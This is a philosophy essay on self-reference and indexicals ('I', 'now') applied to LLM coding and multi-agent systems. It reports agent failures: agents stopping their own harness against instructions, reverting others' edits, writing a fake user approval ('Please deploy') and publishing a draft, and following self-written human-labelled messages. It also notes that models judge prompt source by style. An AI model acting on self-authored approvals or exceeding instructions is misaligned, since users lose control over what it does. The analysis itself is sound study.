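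In his 2022 paper, Perry says that he never claimed that action requires an indexical in the mind. He had called an indexical essential in speech. He imagines Jane, who tells her office-mate Fred that a committee meeting starts at noon. Then she looks at her watch, says that it starts *now*, and rushes off. Both remarks refer to the same time, but only the one with "now" explains to Fred why she is leaving. So Perry and Millikan disagree less about thought than the titles of their papers suggest. His point about what a listener learns from a word matters when agents send messages to each other.

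### Three agents and a task list

A language model with a harness has something like the robot's two channels. If the model writes a shell command, the harness runs it in the agent's own session. If the model writes a message, the harness passes it to a user or another agent, who may or may not act on it. But the robot picks a channel by checking its files, whereas the model picks one by writing a kind of output that the harness recognizes. Sending a message is also something the agent does itself. The call that sends it names the recipient but not the agent making the call, just as "Have Tom close the door" mentions only Tom.

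An agent working alone never needs to mark who acts, because it is always the same agent. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, the documentation for an experimental feature of its coding harness, describes a setting where the acting agent varies. One session, the lead, starts several teammates and names each one. Each teammate has its own context window and doesn't receive the lead's conversation history. Each agent has an inbox file named after it. An agent sends a message by giving the recipient's name, and the harness writes the message to the recipient's inbox. The team usually also shares a task list, from which the lead assigns tasks or teammates claim them.

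In one of Anthropic's examples, three teammates review a proposed code change, one for security, one for performance and one for test coverage. Suppose the user asks the lead to name them Alder, Birch and Cedar, and the same model runs all three. Alder and Birch then differ only in their inputs and in what the harness does with their outputs.

| Event | What settles who acts | Does Alder need its own name? |
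|---|---|---|
| The lead messages Alder: "Check the login code for security holes" | the inbox | no |
| Alder runs a search command | Alder's session | no |
| The task list assigns the security review to Alder | the name on the list | yes |
| Alder claims a task that nobody has | whoever claims it first | no, but the others must see that someone has taken it |
| Cedar sends both others the text "Birch should fix the test and Alder should rerun it" | the names in the text | yes |

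The lead's message can leave out who is to act, because only Alder receives it. The name "Alder" is on the inbox, where the harness uses it. The task list is different because all three agents read the same entry, but only one should act on it. Van Leeuwen's *Perry on Self-Knowledge* (2012) opens with a similar case, in which an airport loudspeaker announces "John Perry to the counter at Gate 27A" and one man leaves the window and walks to the counter. To respond this way, he must believe that he is John Perry. For mixed teams, Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* advises that people and agents agree on who does what.

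Suppose the harness puts "Your name is Alder" into one session's input. "Your" is an indexical in a public language, and it refers to the right agent because the harness puts the sentence only in that agent's input. If the model then acts on tasks assigned to Alder and leaves Birch's tasks alone, the name "Alder" has the same connection to action in that session as the robot's Designated Agent file. The name isn't an indexical, since it refers to the same agent when Birch or Cedar reads it. It also plausibly has the function that Millikan's account requires, because the lead gives out names so that teammates will act on what concerns them. A name in the prompt and correct routing therefore seem to be enough for dividing up work.

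But the name and the routing have to agree. Suppose a fault swaps Alder's inbox with Birch's. When the lead writes "Check how fast the login page loads" to Birch, Alder receives the message and does the work, because the order doesn't say who should carry it out and so whoever receives it acts on it. Alder would still take the right tasks from the shared list, because it looks for its name there. If the harness told two sessions that their name was Alder, both would respond to the same assignment.

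Engineers could also remove the need for the name by showing each agent only its own tasks. The harness would match names to sessions, so "Alder" would no longer have to appear in Alder's input. The bees could leave out the hive because they never had to allow for a different one. The agents do differ, but the harness can handle the difference for the model. Whether an agent needs a name for itself therefore depends partly on the design of its harness.

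When agents write to each other, the word "I" becomes a real indexical. If Birch writes "I'll fix the login test", Alder has to know who sent the message, just as Alvin had to sign his postcard. According to Anthropic, the harness labels the message for the receiving agent as coming from another Claude session and not from the user. A teammate can't approve a permission request on the user's behalf, and if the harness refuses one teammate an action, that teammate can't get around the refusal by asking another. So the harness relies on its own record of who sent the message, not on how the message describes its sender.

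### Does a general-purpose agent need an "I"?

In *So You Think You Exist?*, Ismael and Pollock also imagine how to build a robot, but they conclude that a sophisticated one needs a mental "I", a term that refers to the agent without describing it. They allow that simpler agents can do without one. A program that reasons about chess moves has to tell the present position from later ones, but it has only one board, so it doesn't need "here".

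They give several reasons why a more general agent needs an "I":

- Goals: people mostly want things for themselves. A robot could express such goals with a description such as "the first type 17 robot constructed" if that description were sure to pick it out wherever it went. In an unpredictable world, no description is sure to do so.
- Abilities: to plan, an agent must judge what it can do. As its skills change, it has to learn this from what it has done on purpose, so it must be able to tell its own actions from things that merely happen.
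- Memory: no collection of purely descriptive memories implies that one of the people in them was oneself. Some memories must therefore already be about oneself as oneself.

They also argue that a robot would be brittle if it located everything relative to a body it knew only by description. If it found out that nothing fitted the description, it would lose its grounds for everything it had learned by perception.

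The code review supports their case against descriptions. Suppose Alder identifies itself only as "the security reviewer". If the lead gives the security review to Cedar and moves Alder to performance, Alder will keep taking security tasks that now belong to Cedar. The name "Alder" avoids this mistake, and it is neither a description nor an "I". Millikan's "@RM" doesn't describe its bearer either. So the argument rules out descriptions, but it doesn't show that the agent needs "I" rather than an active name.

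Ismael and Pollock could reply that the name works only because the harness ensures that only one agent has it. They already allow substitutes for "I" in narrow, known environments like this one. But the environment sometimes changes. When a user resumes a saved session, Anthropic's harness keeps the task list but doesn't restore teammates that ran inside the lead's terminal, so the lead may have to start new ones. If it names one of them Alder, that agent will find tasks that the lead assigned to the earlier Alder. A written "I" would have the same problem, because a new agent could just as easily take over the earlier agent's "I". A session's connection to its own tool calls stays reliable, but neither the name nor "I" creates that connection.

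The point about abilities is harder to dismiss. Anthropic lets the lead start teammates with different sets of tools. If Birch reports that it can't run the tests, Alder shouldn't conclude that it can't run them either, so it has to distinguish its own failures from Birch's. The transcript's format alone can separate them, because Alder's failed calls appear as calls and results, while Birch's failures appear in messages from another session. This provides the distinction that Ismael and Pollock need without any symbol for Alder. Still, the transcript alone can't rule out that the model turns this difference in format into an inner representation of itself.

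Ismael and Pollock are closer to Millikan than their conclusion suggests. They say the design most directly needs a dedicated computer symbol that the program treats in special ways, which also describes the Designated Agent file. They argue that a robot's "I" could do its job without referring to anything, whereas for Millikan "@RM" refers to her. They also compare "I" to the pointer on a satellite navigation screen, which marks a position just by being there. An "I" like this is indexical by Kaplan's definition but not by Millikan's.

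### Messages from agents that began without language

Language models learned the word "I" from human text, so their use of it can't show that agents need such a word. In *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, Wu and Xiao (2026) trained small neural networks that had never seen human language. In each of ten runs, two agents played a ten-step cooperative game. Each agent had a private state with three possible values, which it saw only at the start. At every step, each agent had to choose an action that depended on both its own state and its partner's. Each could send one of seven tokens per step, including one for silence, but wasn't told what any token meant.

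The agents learned to report their own states. In terms of mutual information, *I*(*x*; *y*), which measures how much one learns about *y* from knowing *x*:

- *I*(message; sender's state) ≫ *I*(message; receiver's state)

The agents matched their partner's state 91.1% of the time with messages and 33.3% of the time, the chance level, without them. Each run produced its own code. An agent that received tokens from an agent in a different run did no better on average than one that received none.

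Wu and Xiao call these messages indexical because they mainly carry information about whoever sends them. By Millikan's criterion they aren't indexical. Each agent hears only one partner, so it never has to use the context to work out whose state a token is about. The sender is an unarticulated element, like the hive. Wu and Xiao give the same explanation for why no separate word for the self appeared, which is that the channel already shows who is speaking. They state when such a word would become useful, writing *H* for the uncertainty that remains:

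- *H*(sender | message, channel) > 0

Three agents on a shared channel without labels would meet this condition, but nobody has yet run that experiment.

The more surprising results came after the experimenters added a line that returned each agent's last token to it, but replaced the token with a random one a quarter of the time. In this version, speaking carried a small penalty. When the experimenters made the returned token wrong, the sender's probability of speaking at the next step rose by 23 percentage points. The effect disappeared in a control where the line carried the agent's own tokens from a different game.

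In another version, the agent received its own token and its partner's in random order, without labels. A change to its own token raised its probability of speaking by 24 points, while a change to its partner's raised it by only 7. The agents had therefore learned, at least partly, to tell which token was theirs. A simple classifier could also use a network's internal activity to identify the token it had chosen to send with perfect accuracy, even when the channel had altered that token. The agents apparently recognized their own tokens by comparing them with what they had chosen to send. Molyneux and Teller's robot does much the same when it waves an arm and looks in the mirror for the figure that waves.

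The missing self-word is evidence about communication rather than thought, so it doesn't test claim (a). The later appearance of such a word wouldn't test it either. The internal activity is better evidence about thought, or whatever these networks have in its place. By the third step, a classifier could read both the agent's own state and its partner's from that activity almost perfectly, so the agent had some way of keeping them apart. It could do this without a term for itself by storing the two states in different places, just as Alder's transcript records Alder's failures and Birch's in different formats.

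Wu and Xiao's own condition suggests that the agents in a three-agent game would need to refer to themselves by name, as Tarzan does, if their channel has no labels. Wu and Xiao instead expect the self-word to resemble the pronoun "I". On a channel without labels, a word can reduce uncertainty about who is speaking only if different agents use different words. If all three used the same word for themselves, as English speakers use "I", a listener could not tell from it who was speaking, just as the reader of the postcard with the illegible signature cannot tell who wrote it.

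## An agent that reads about itself without knowing it

In *Putting I-Thoughts to Work*, Santiago Echeverri tells a story in which an angry teacher shouts, "Please, leave the room!" Echeverri looks around the class. Laura always has good grades, Paul is the teacher's nephew, and Echeverri has been struggling to follow the history lesson. He thinks, "He is talking to me," and decides to leave.

All three pupils heard the same words, and nothing in the words picked out one of them. To explain what the pupil had to do, Echeverri distinguishes two kinds of channel through which people get information. A reflexive channel always carries information about its owner. In normal conditions, for example, your sense of where your limbs are never carries information about anyone else's limbs. A non-reflexive channel carries information about its owner only some of the time. Mirrors show other people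 too, so you can fail to recognise your own reflection, and most of what you hear or read is about something other than you. Vision is mixed, because it shows you cups and other people, but always from where you are.

If you see a ball flying towards you, you don't have to work out who it is approaching. You can simply make yourself explicit and think, "That ball is approaching me." Echeverri calls this articulation. When information comes through a non-reflexive channel, you have to find out that it concerns you and turn it into a thought about yourself. Echeverri calls this anchoring, and it is what the pupil does with the shout. Anchoring doesn't have to lead to action. Perry anchored the news that somebody was spilling sugar, but he could have thought only that he was clumsy and left the sack as it was.

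Millikan's claim (c), that most intentions contain no part that represents the thinker, leaves open which thoughts still need a self-name. On Echeverri's distinction, the most likely are thoughts that use information that could have been about someone else.

### A plain name, a wired name and a rule

What does the pupil use to think of himself in "He is talking to me"? Millikan's answer is an active self-name, a name tied to the thinker's abilities to act. Echeverri argues for a concept with an indexical rule:

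- whenever someone has a thought containing *I*, that *I* refers to whoever is having the thought

A name has a different rule. *Santiago* stands for Santiago, and it makes no difference who is thinking.

Echeverri's argument relies on two principles. First, a representation succeeds at its job because of how it relates to what it represents. A map of New York gets a tourist to a restaurant there because its marks correspond to the city's streets, whereas a map of Paris could do so only by luck. He finds this principle in Millikan's account of the bee dance, so he takes himself to be arguing on her terms. Second, an explanation should be as specific as the thing it explains. If a bus killed Johnny, "an object hit him" is not specific enough, because a pillow is also an object. "A bus travelling at the speed of light hit him" is too specific, because it implies that a warning from his mother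 could not have saved him.

The thing to explain here is a pattern. When a barista shouts "Santiago, hot latte!", Echeverri thinks that his latte is ready and picks up the cup. In the classroom he thinks that the teacher means him and gets up. Again and again, a thought about oneself leads to something that matters to the person who had the thought. Echeverri compares four versions of the classroom:

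| Context | What Santiago thinks | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | "He is talking to me" | he decides to leave |
| C2 | "He is talking to Santiago", without realising that he is Santiago | he doesn't decide to leave |
| C3 | "He is talking to me" | he decides to stay, to challenge the teacher |
| C4 | "He is talking to me" | he wonders when the teacher will stop bullying him |

The plain name refers to Santiago in both C1 and C2, so its reference to him can't explain why he gets up in one case and not the other.

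Millikan can exclude C2 by tying the self-name to his abilities and dispositions. Echeverri objects that this explains too much, because in C3 and C4 the same thought leads to something other than leaving. He also thinks the tie violates the principle about success, because it is inside the head and needn't involve the outside world. The self-name would then be an exception to Millikan's general theory.

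The indexical rule is meant to fit all four contexts. If *I* stands for whoever is thinking, then whatever follows an *I*-thought should take for granted that the person thought about is the thinker. Leaving the room, staying in defiance and wondering about the bullying all take this for granted. In C2, Santiago uses only a plain name, whose rule doesn't connect him with the thought, and nothing he does takes for granted that he is the person he is thinking about.

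### What Millikan could answer

Millikan's best reply is that she ties the self-name to abilities, and having an ability does not push someone towards one particular act. A pupil who knows how to get himself out of the room also knows how to keep himself in his chair, and both require the same control over the same body. In C4 the self-name combines with other thoughts that contain it, as any name does, and here those thoughts are memories of earlier bullying. Echeverri's charge would be fair against a name that set off the same response whenever it occurred. Millikan does speak of "dispositions to act" as well as abilities, which gives him some reason to read her that way. But the robot's Designated Agent file is also tied to action, and the robot can still reason with it at length before there is any instruction to send.

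Echeverri considers a weaker reply, that the defiant pupil is disposed to leave but other desires mask the disposition. He answers that intelligent behaviour comes from many mental states acting together. Hilary Putnam's imaginary super-Spartans, for instance, feel pain and dislike it but never wince. This answer doesn't count against the reply from abilities, which doesn't require the pupil to have a hidden disposition to leave.

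The comparison in C2 is also uneven. Echeverri tests the plain name without giving it any special role in the pupil's mind, but his own rule needs such a role too. A pupil's brain could contain a symbol that refers to whoever is thinking it, while the parts of his brain that make plans treat the symbol like a classmate's name. Echeverri's rule would be true of this symbol, but the pupil would still sit there waiting for someone else to leave. To rule out this case, Echeverri has to assume that thinkers use the symbol as a symbol for themselves. If he can take this use for granted and ask only why it succeeds, Millikan can do the same. Her explanation would be that the name refers to the person whose body it controls, and that relation does extend into the world.

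Echeverri's rule still has one advantage because it covers Laura, Paul and Santiago at once, whereas Millikan gives each of them a separate name. Millikan could add that every thinker's active self-name refers to that thinker, but this is very close to Echeverri's rule. They would then disagree about whether it is the rule for one concept that all thinkers share or a general truth about many private names.

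They also disagree about what it takes to be an indexical. Echeverri thinks Millikan demands too much by requiring that an interpreter look up an indexical's referent in its context. Psychologists don't deny that people have mental maps just because nobody compares them with landmarks as a hiker does with a paper map. But Millikan has a reason to require the lookup. According to the orthodox doctrine, indexicals work inside the thinker, connecting what she knows with what she does. A rule that no part of her consults can't make that connection, even though it may describe it correctly.

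In anchoring, the pupil uses the context to work out who is meant by the teacher's shout, which is public speech. Once he has thought "He is talking to me", he doesn't also have to work out who "me" is. So although anchoring can look like a counterexample to Millikan, it is compatible with her account.

### What reaches a language model about itself

People have reflexive channels that work without words, and a language model has few if any. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, argue that everything such an agent deals with, including its environment, instructions and own actions, goes through tokens of text. The model receives descriptions of things that another agent would sense, so descriptions of its own actions arrive in the same stream as descriptions of everyone else's.

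When the harness sends the history back to the model, it uses role labels to mark the model's earlier output as the assistant's and the person's messages as the user's, and it matches each tool result to its call. If all goes well, text with the assistant label is always the model's own, so the label makes a reflexive channel for the question of who wrote what. The result of a tool call is more like vision. A folder listing is about the folder, but it always comes from this agent's own command.

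A nerve from your arm can't start carrying signals from someone else's arm, except in a thought experiment. A role label, however, is only text, and it helps the model identify where a passage comes from only if the harness puts it in the right place and the model relies on it. Models often don't rely on it enough. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) found that they judge a passage's source more by its style than by its label.

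Most other text is non-reflexive. A server log, a list of running processes, a record of edits or an email from a customer may be about the agent, but its author may not have known that, and the harness usually doesn't label it as being about the agent. To use such information correctly, the agent has to anchor it to itself.

### Stopping one's own process and undoing edits

In a constructed example, the coding agent from the web shop has to restart a test server. It lists the running processes and sees several called "node", after the program that runs the server. It writes a command that stops all of them. But its own harness also runs on node, so the command stops the harness along with the server, and the agent stops in the middle of its task.

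Users have reported real cases like this. In one, the agent had instructions not to stop processes by name, but it filtered a list of processes by name and stopped every match. It had made the same mistake on an earlier turn. Each time, the model received only a notice that something had interrupted the tool, so the shutdown looked like the result of an unreliable tool rather than something the agent had done to itself.

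Engineers could prevent this accident by making the harness refuse any command that would stop the harness itself or the programs it depends on. The model would then need no representation of its own process, just as an agent whose harness shows it only its own tasks doesn't need its own name. Alternatively, the harness could include its own process number in the model's input, and the model could check each command against it. This works only if the model treats that number differently from the others on the list, which makes the number an active self-name.

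Agents also undo their own work, but here the evidence for a failure of anchoring is weaker. Vaughan (2026), a blog article for users of OpenAI's Codex, summarises a study of coding agents that destroyed their own correct patches. A detector flagged runs in which the agent's work was losing coherence, typically more than four-fifths of the way through. The flagged runs failed 94% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. These agents may have known that the patch was theirs and changed their minds for bad reasons, as human programmers do. Vaughan's recommended remedy doesn't depend on which explanation is right. Codex saves a checkpoint before each edit, so the user can go back to the version that worked.

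An agent can also undo others' work. *Agent trying to do git diff/git status*, a user's bug report about the coding tool Cursor, describes an agent that listed all recent changes to the files at the end of almost every task. It mistook edits by the user or another agent for unintended changes and tried to reverse them. It may have thought it had made the edits by accident, or just that nobody had asked for them. The agent couldn't have checked either belief against the list, which shows the changed lines but not who changed them.

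The user mentions that the problem arises when agents work without a git worktree, a separate working copy of the files. If each agent has its own copy and nobody else touches it, every change in the list is the agent's own. By separating the copies, the engineer turns a non-reflexive channel into a reflexive one, and the agent no longer has anything to anchor.

### Agents that take their own words for the user's

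In January 2026 the programmer Gareth Dwyer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for the five worst typos in a draft article. The agent found five and then wrote, "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy." It published the draft with the typos in it (Dwyer 2026, *The worst bug I’ve seen so far in Claude Code*). When Dwyer questioned this, the agent replied that he had written the message. In another session it asked whether to continue a search for cheap flights, then answered as if it were Dwyer, saying that this was enough, thanking itself, and promising to check the remaining routes by hand.

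"Please deploy" can safely omit who should deploy, because only one agent can act on it, but omitting who is asking is dangerous. A request to publish carries different authority when it comes from the user, so an agent that is wrong about who made the request is also wrong about what it may do.

Dwyer suspected that the harness was labelling the model's internal messages as the user's. If he was right, the model correctly read a mislabelled input, like a person who obeys a letter with a forged signature. The follow-up article, *Claude mixes up who said what* (Dwyer, 2026), reports similar cases from other users. One agent asked itself, "Shall I commit this progress?" and took the question as the user's approval. Readers also reported the confusion with other companies' models and interfaces, so a fault in one harness can't easily explain every case. The confusion seemed more common when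 a conversation had nearly filled the model's context window.

Some cases suggest that the error comes from the model. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Young describes Claude Code agents that had to check on training runs at intervals. Between checks, an agent would sometimes write a message labelled as coming from a human and then follow it, for instance by changing how it monitored the run. A correct label from the harness would conflict with the false one the model had just written, and might not override it.

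The most informative exchange comes from a commenter on Young's post. The agent had asked whether to save its changes. A notice then appeared that another agent had finished an experiment, followed by the line "Yes, please commit." The interface displayed this line with the same mark as the agent's other messages, which suggests that the harness had recorded it as the agent's. The user interrupted and wrote that he hadn't typed it. The agent answered that the message had appeared to come from the user but hadn't, and that it would disregard it, but it didn't say that it had written the message itself. Correcting its mistake about the user was enough to stop it from acting, even though it hadn't anchored the message to itself.

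Agents may also lack information that would help them recognise their own words. Young notes that many reasoning models lose their reasoning from earlier turns when the user sends a new message, although they normally keep it between tool calls. According to Anthropic's documentation, its recent models keep earlier reasoning by default, but Young's informal tests suggested that Claude Code removed it anyway. The small networks in Wu and Xiao's game could recognise their own altered tokens because they still had a trace of what they had meant to send. A model that has lost its earlier reasoning has to judge from the message and its label whether it wrote the message.

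### Customers who start to talk like sellers

These reports are anecdotes, so they don't show how often agents lose track of who is who. Two experiments have measured a related failure in conversations between agents. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) paired a customer agent with a seller agent and had them book a hotel room, buy a car or arrange supplies. Sometimes the customer agent began to talk like the seller. In one conversation, for example, the customer agent proposed a package to the hotel agent, which accepted.

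They tested 22 versions of customer models with three sellers and three sets of instructions, in more than 2,500 conversations. A language model judged whether either agent had abandoned its role, and it agreed with human readers on 91.1% of a sample of 150. The share of conversations in which an agent abandoned its role ranged from 5% to 70%, depending on the model. For GPT-4o, it was 58% in car sales but 17% in supply contracts. On average, the confusion began after seven or eight turns. About 93% of all conversations ended in a completed deal, so a test that counted only deals would have missed the problem.

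Reasoning made little difference. Models that reasoned before answering lost their role in 32.8% of conversations, compared with 37.7% for models that didn't, and more reasoning didn't lower the rate. Explicit instructions to represent only the customer's interests didn't fix the problem either. Gemini-2.5-Flash lost its role in between 64% and 73% of conversations under every set of instructions.

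An agent can talk like a hotel and still keep track of which messages it sent, so echoing is not the same as failing to recognise one's own words. Habit is a more likely cause, since developers train these models to serve customers and in this experiment some had to play customers. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, because the customer lost its role more often than the seller did. The small model Llama-3.1-8B had an echoing rate of only 11.5%, lower than that of many larger models, and it would be odd if it had a better grasp of itself than they do.

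The most effective remedy was to make each agent fill in two fields on every turn, first a short description of its own role and then its message. Only the message went to the other agent. With this format the rate was about 9%, but that figure isn't comparable with the overall averages because the test covered only GPT and Claude Sonnet models, not Gemini. Still, the role description seems to have helped the agent that wrote it. It works like a small written self-representation that the agent renews before each message.

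Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, changed the labels instead. In their simulations a client with an invented life story talks to an adviser. The program stores each utterance with a fixed speaker, client or responder. Before an agent's next turn, it replaces the speakers' names with labels relative to that agent. For agent *i* and speaker *s*:

- φᵢ(*s*) = SELF if *s* = *i*
- φᵢ(*s*) = PARTNER if *s* ≠ *i*

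The words and their order stay the same. Luo and Laban compared histories that use relative labels with ordinary ones that use role labels, keeping the same models and life stories. Human readers found echoing in 9% to 82% of conversations with role labels, depending on which models were paired, and in none with relative labels in any of the nine pairings. A language model that also judged the conversations still flagged 3% to 24% of those with relative labels. Its rate fell in eight pairings but rose in the ninth, from 4% to 7%. So the relative labels probably helped a great deal, but the finding of no echoing depends on the human readers' judgement.

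The agents in the hotel experiment also each had their own version of the conversation, through ordinary chat interfaces, and many of them still echoed. Good labels are therefore unlikely to be enough for every model and task. Both experiments used models that are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

The SELF label bears on the dispute between Echeverri and Millikan. The program that writes the labels follows a rule much like Echeverri's: SELF stands for the agent whose input contains it. An engineer needs this rule to explain why one label works for both agents, but neither agent has to apply it. The harness settles what the label refers to before the text arrives. In the client's input SELF always stands for the client, so the client can treat it as a name, and Millikan would say that it isn't an indexical for the client. This doesn't settle how the model represents the agent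 internally. Echeverri warns against inferring from a child's use of her own name that her thought contains a name, and the same caution applies to a model that reads or writes "SELF".

### The missing photos

Even when every role label is correct, an agent can fail to realize that it is reading about itself, just as Perry failed to realize in the supermarket that he was the shopper making the mess. In another constructed example, the user has told the web shop's agent to clear temporary files every hour, and somebody has stored the product photos among them. A colleague emails the agent: "Something keeps deleting our photos. Please find out what it is." The agent restores the photos from a backup and reads the server log, which lists deletions by shell process 4312. It reports that process 4312 is to blame and starts looking for whoever is running it. Process 4312 is the agent's own shell,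 and at the next hourly cleaning the agent deletes the photos again.

The harness has labelled everything correctly. The email carries the colleague's name, and the log appears as the result of the agent's own command. But the agent doesn't know that process 4312 is the shell that runs its calls. It can find this out by running a command that prints the process number of whichever shell runs it. This command gives the agent a reflexive channel, and using it is like the robot waving an arm at the mirror.

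Once the agent has made the connection, it might stop the cleaning, continue because the user ordered it, or ask the colleague to move the photos. Echeverri found this flexibility in the classroom. The agent can have it with only the name "process 4312", as long as the model can reason with the name and treats it as the name of the place where its own commands run.

Here too, engineers could have the harness mark every log line that came from the agent's own shell. So for logs, process lists, edits and chat histories, either better labels or a self-representation in the model could prevent the mistake. Most of the documented failures involve these kinds of text, so they are poor evidence that agents need to represent themselves, and no evidence that the representation would have to be indexical.

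The email is harder. If the colleague had written that "the new cleaning bot" was deleting photos, the harness would have had no record to match with that description. Engineers can label only the sources they have thought of, and nobody can list in advance all the ways people describe agents. The model itself has to anchor such text to the agent, so it needs some representation of the agent.

That representation could be as plain as a line in the input such as "Commands run in shell process 4312". The line contains neither "I" nor "you", but it would be enough if the model took it into account when writing its next command. If the model read the line and cleared the folder anyway, changing the line to "You are process 4312" might help, but only by getting the model to use what it had already read.

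## A note that says "now", read by a later session

Suppose the agent is migrating the web shop's customer records to a new database, which takes several hours. Before its session ends, the agent adds the line "The migration is running now" to its memory file, a text file that the harness includes in the input of every later session. A new session starts the next morning with that line in its input. By then the migration has finished or crashed, but if the model takes "now" to mean that morning, it will leave the records alone and wait.

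The tool call that started the migration contained no word for the time and didn't need one, because the harness ran the command as soon as the model had written it. But even an agent that never has to represent itself may have to represent the time in its notes, because it acts at many different moments.

### Knowing that the meeting is at noon

Perry's professor knows all morning that his meeting starts at noon, but he gets up only when he comes to believe that it is starting now. He might say that he is leaving because the meeting starts at noon. Perry points out that this explains his departure only if he also believes that it is noon, and not, say, five in the afternoon.

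Perry calls beliefs about what time it is, where one is and who one is "locating beliefs". Two lost campers with the same guidebook may agree that every sentence in it is true and still disagree about where they are. Similarly, an agent may have the line "Switch to the new database at 03:00" in its memory file, but it can't follow that instruction unless it can find out when it is 03:00.

### The time of a splash

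According to Millikan, the professor combines "I am going to the meeting at noon" with "It is now noon" and concludes "I am now going to the meeting." This conclusion is a pushmi-pullyu, because it both represents what he is doing and gets him to do it. The "I" in his thought can't be indexical, since it always refers to the same thinker. But the "now" refers to different times as the day goes on, which seems to be just what an indexical does.

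Millikan answers with scale drawings. In a drawing of a building, one centimetre may represent a metre, and in a drawing of an insect, it may represent a millimetre. In a cross-stitch pattern, one centimetre may represent one centimetre. The pattern's lengths represent lengths equal to themselves, but this doesn't make them indexicals. A beaver's warning follows a similar rule:

- splash at place *p* and time *t* → danger at place *p* and time *t*

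Likewise, the time of the professor's thought represents the time of the meeting. He doesn't have to find out when he is having the thought, as the reader of a postcard has to find out who wrote it. Suppose he was wrong about the time, and an hour later he thinks that the meeting is starting now. Millikan says this is a different thought, not the same indexical thought in a new context. She compares him to a cartographer who corrects a map by moving the dot for Chicago.

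This account fits the tool call well. The migration starts at four o'clock if the model writes the command at four, and at six if it writes it at six. So the time of the call represents the time of the action, although the call leaves out who is to act. But the rule fails if the harness holds the call for two hours until the user returns to approve it. The command then runs at a time that the call didn't represent, when somebody else may be using the database.

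The note is harder for the account because it lasts. Beavers respond to a splash when it happens, but a later session that reads the note has only the words. To find out when the migration was running, it has to find out when somebody wrote the line. The file's modification time may not help, because it changes whenever anybody edits any part of the file. The reader needs context to interpret "now", so the note is indexical by Millikan's criterion.

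Millikan can accept this if the note is a message in public language, like the undated postcard from Barcelona. But a memory file is also the agent's memory, and if the agent continues from one session to the next, the note looks more like a stored belief. People also remember things they once thought of as happening now. Millikan explains how such a thought represents its time when it occurs, but not what form it takes in memory an hour later.

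### Ball's dilemma

The philosopher Derek Ball argues in *Can There Be Indexical Thoughts?* that if thinking is computation, no indexical thought can explain cases like the professor's. Storage is central to his argument, which starts with a simple mechanism for reasoning. Whenever the mechanism has a representation X and another of the form "if X, then Y", it produces Y. To do this reliably, it has to detect that X is of the same type in both. If it treated representations with different contents as the same type, it would draw invalid conclusions.

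Now suppose a mind contains an indexical, NOW. At three o'clock it stores "NOW it is three", and at four it stores "NOW it is four". The two occurrences of NOW either belong to the same type, as far as the mechanism is concerned, or they don't:

- Same type: the mechanism can combine the two beliefs and conclude that some time is both three o'clock and four o'clock.
- Different types: there is no reason to call them a single indexical, any more than there is to call the names "Anna", "Bill" and "Carla" a single indexical.

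The mechanism could avoid the bad inference by combining NOW thoughts only if they were formed at the same time, but then it would have to record a time with each of them, as in "NOW (3:00)". Ball says this looks like a name for three o'clock, so nothing indexical is left.

Ball also argues that similar behaviour needn't come from the same type of thought, so the different types don't belong together just because they do the same job. Someone who groups them this way could cite Perry's observation that professors who think "The meeting is starting now" have something in common, even though those down the hall will go to the meeting and those across campus will curse. Ball replies by imagining a creature with a parasite whose movements feel like hunger. The creature thinks "The parasite is hungry" and eats. This thought works much as "I am hungry" does in people, but it is about the parasite.

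A memory file can go wrong in the way Ball describes. If Monday's note is "The migration is running now" and Tuesday's is "The migration is not running now", the file contradicts itself until something connects each note with its day. Once each line includes a date, "now" adds nothing. But if the harness keeps the dates in a separate record, "now" is still an indexical by Millikan's criterion. Ball's conclusion therefore depends on counting the recorded time as part of the representation. This is reasonable within a single mind, where any mechanism that reasons correctly has to use the recorded time along with the rest of the representation. It is less reasonable for a file, because other programs may copy it without its dates.

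A dated belief also isn't enough to make the professor get up, since he already believed "The meeting starts at 12:00" while he was sitting in his chair. Ball accepts that his behaviour still needs an explanation and says it will have to come from elsewhere. Millikan's account could provide one, since it concerns the thought that makes him move rather than the beliefs he stores.

### Thinking in English and running a script

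People sometimes think in words, and the sentence "Now it is three o'clock" may run through someone's head. Ball considers whether this proves that some thoughts are indexical. He compares the brain to a computer, which can run only its own machine language. To run a program in another language, the computer can either compile it, which means translating the whole program first, or use an interpreter, which translates each instruction as needed. Ball argues that a brain that stores English sentences must likewise have some way to translate them into its own basic code. It might record when it stored "The meeting starts now" and then replace "now" with that time. If the basic code contains no indexicals, "now" can't be essential to what the brain does.

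These layers can appear in an agent when the model gives bash, an interpreter, a backup command that includes the expression `$(date +%F)`. Bash replaces the expression with the current date just before running the command, so the file's name might become `backup-2026-12-04`. The expression works like the word "today", but the finished file name contains only a date. A harness could likewise replace "now" in a memory note with the date and time when the model writes the note.

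But the interpreter gets the date by reading the computer's clock. The same instruction to read the clock gives a different result each time. Nothing has to work out which moment the instruction is about, because the processor carries it out on reaching it. So the translation of "now" depends on an instruction that works because of when it runs, and that instruction is closer to Millikan's splash than to a name for a time.

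Ball admits that his argument about bad inferences doesn't apply to "I", because a thinker's "I" never changes its referent. He still rejects an indexical "I", partly because Perry's cases about "I" and "now" seem so alike that explaining only one of them by indexicality would be strange.

### Why him, and why then?

Morgan (2023), in *Islands of Perspectival Thought*, argues that the two kinds of case differ because intentional action requires thought about the present as the present, which he calls *de nunc* thought, but does not require *de se* thought. He says philosophers on both sides have usually argued about "I" and assumed that the result would carry over to "now".

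Morgan takes his example of action without *de se* thought from the philosopher Ofra Magidor. Ofra intends that Oxfam receive a donation, and she fishes in her pocket for a banknote. Her intention is about Oxfam, not about herself. She needs no further intention about her hand, just as she needs none about her shoulder muscles. Morgan argues that she is the one who donates because the intention is hers, and an intention can be carried out only in the actions of the person who has it. If you took control of someone else's unconscious body and used it to carry out your plan, the action would still be yours, just as the driver, not the car, is responsible for speeding.

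No similar answer explains why an action happens when it does. Morgan imagines doing his physiotherapy exercises at 12:03. An intention to do them at some time or other doesn't explain why he does them then. An intention to do them at 12:03 explains it only if he knows that it is 12:03, which is the professor's problem again. The time at which he has the intention doesn't explain it either, because people often act on an intention hours after forming it. So he needs a thought like "now is the time to do it". Morgan thinks the difference arises because an agent exists at many times and has to choose among them, but never has to choose which agent to be.

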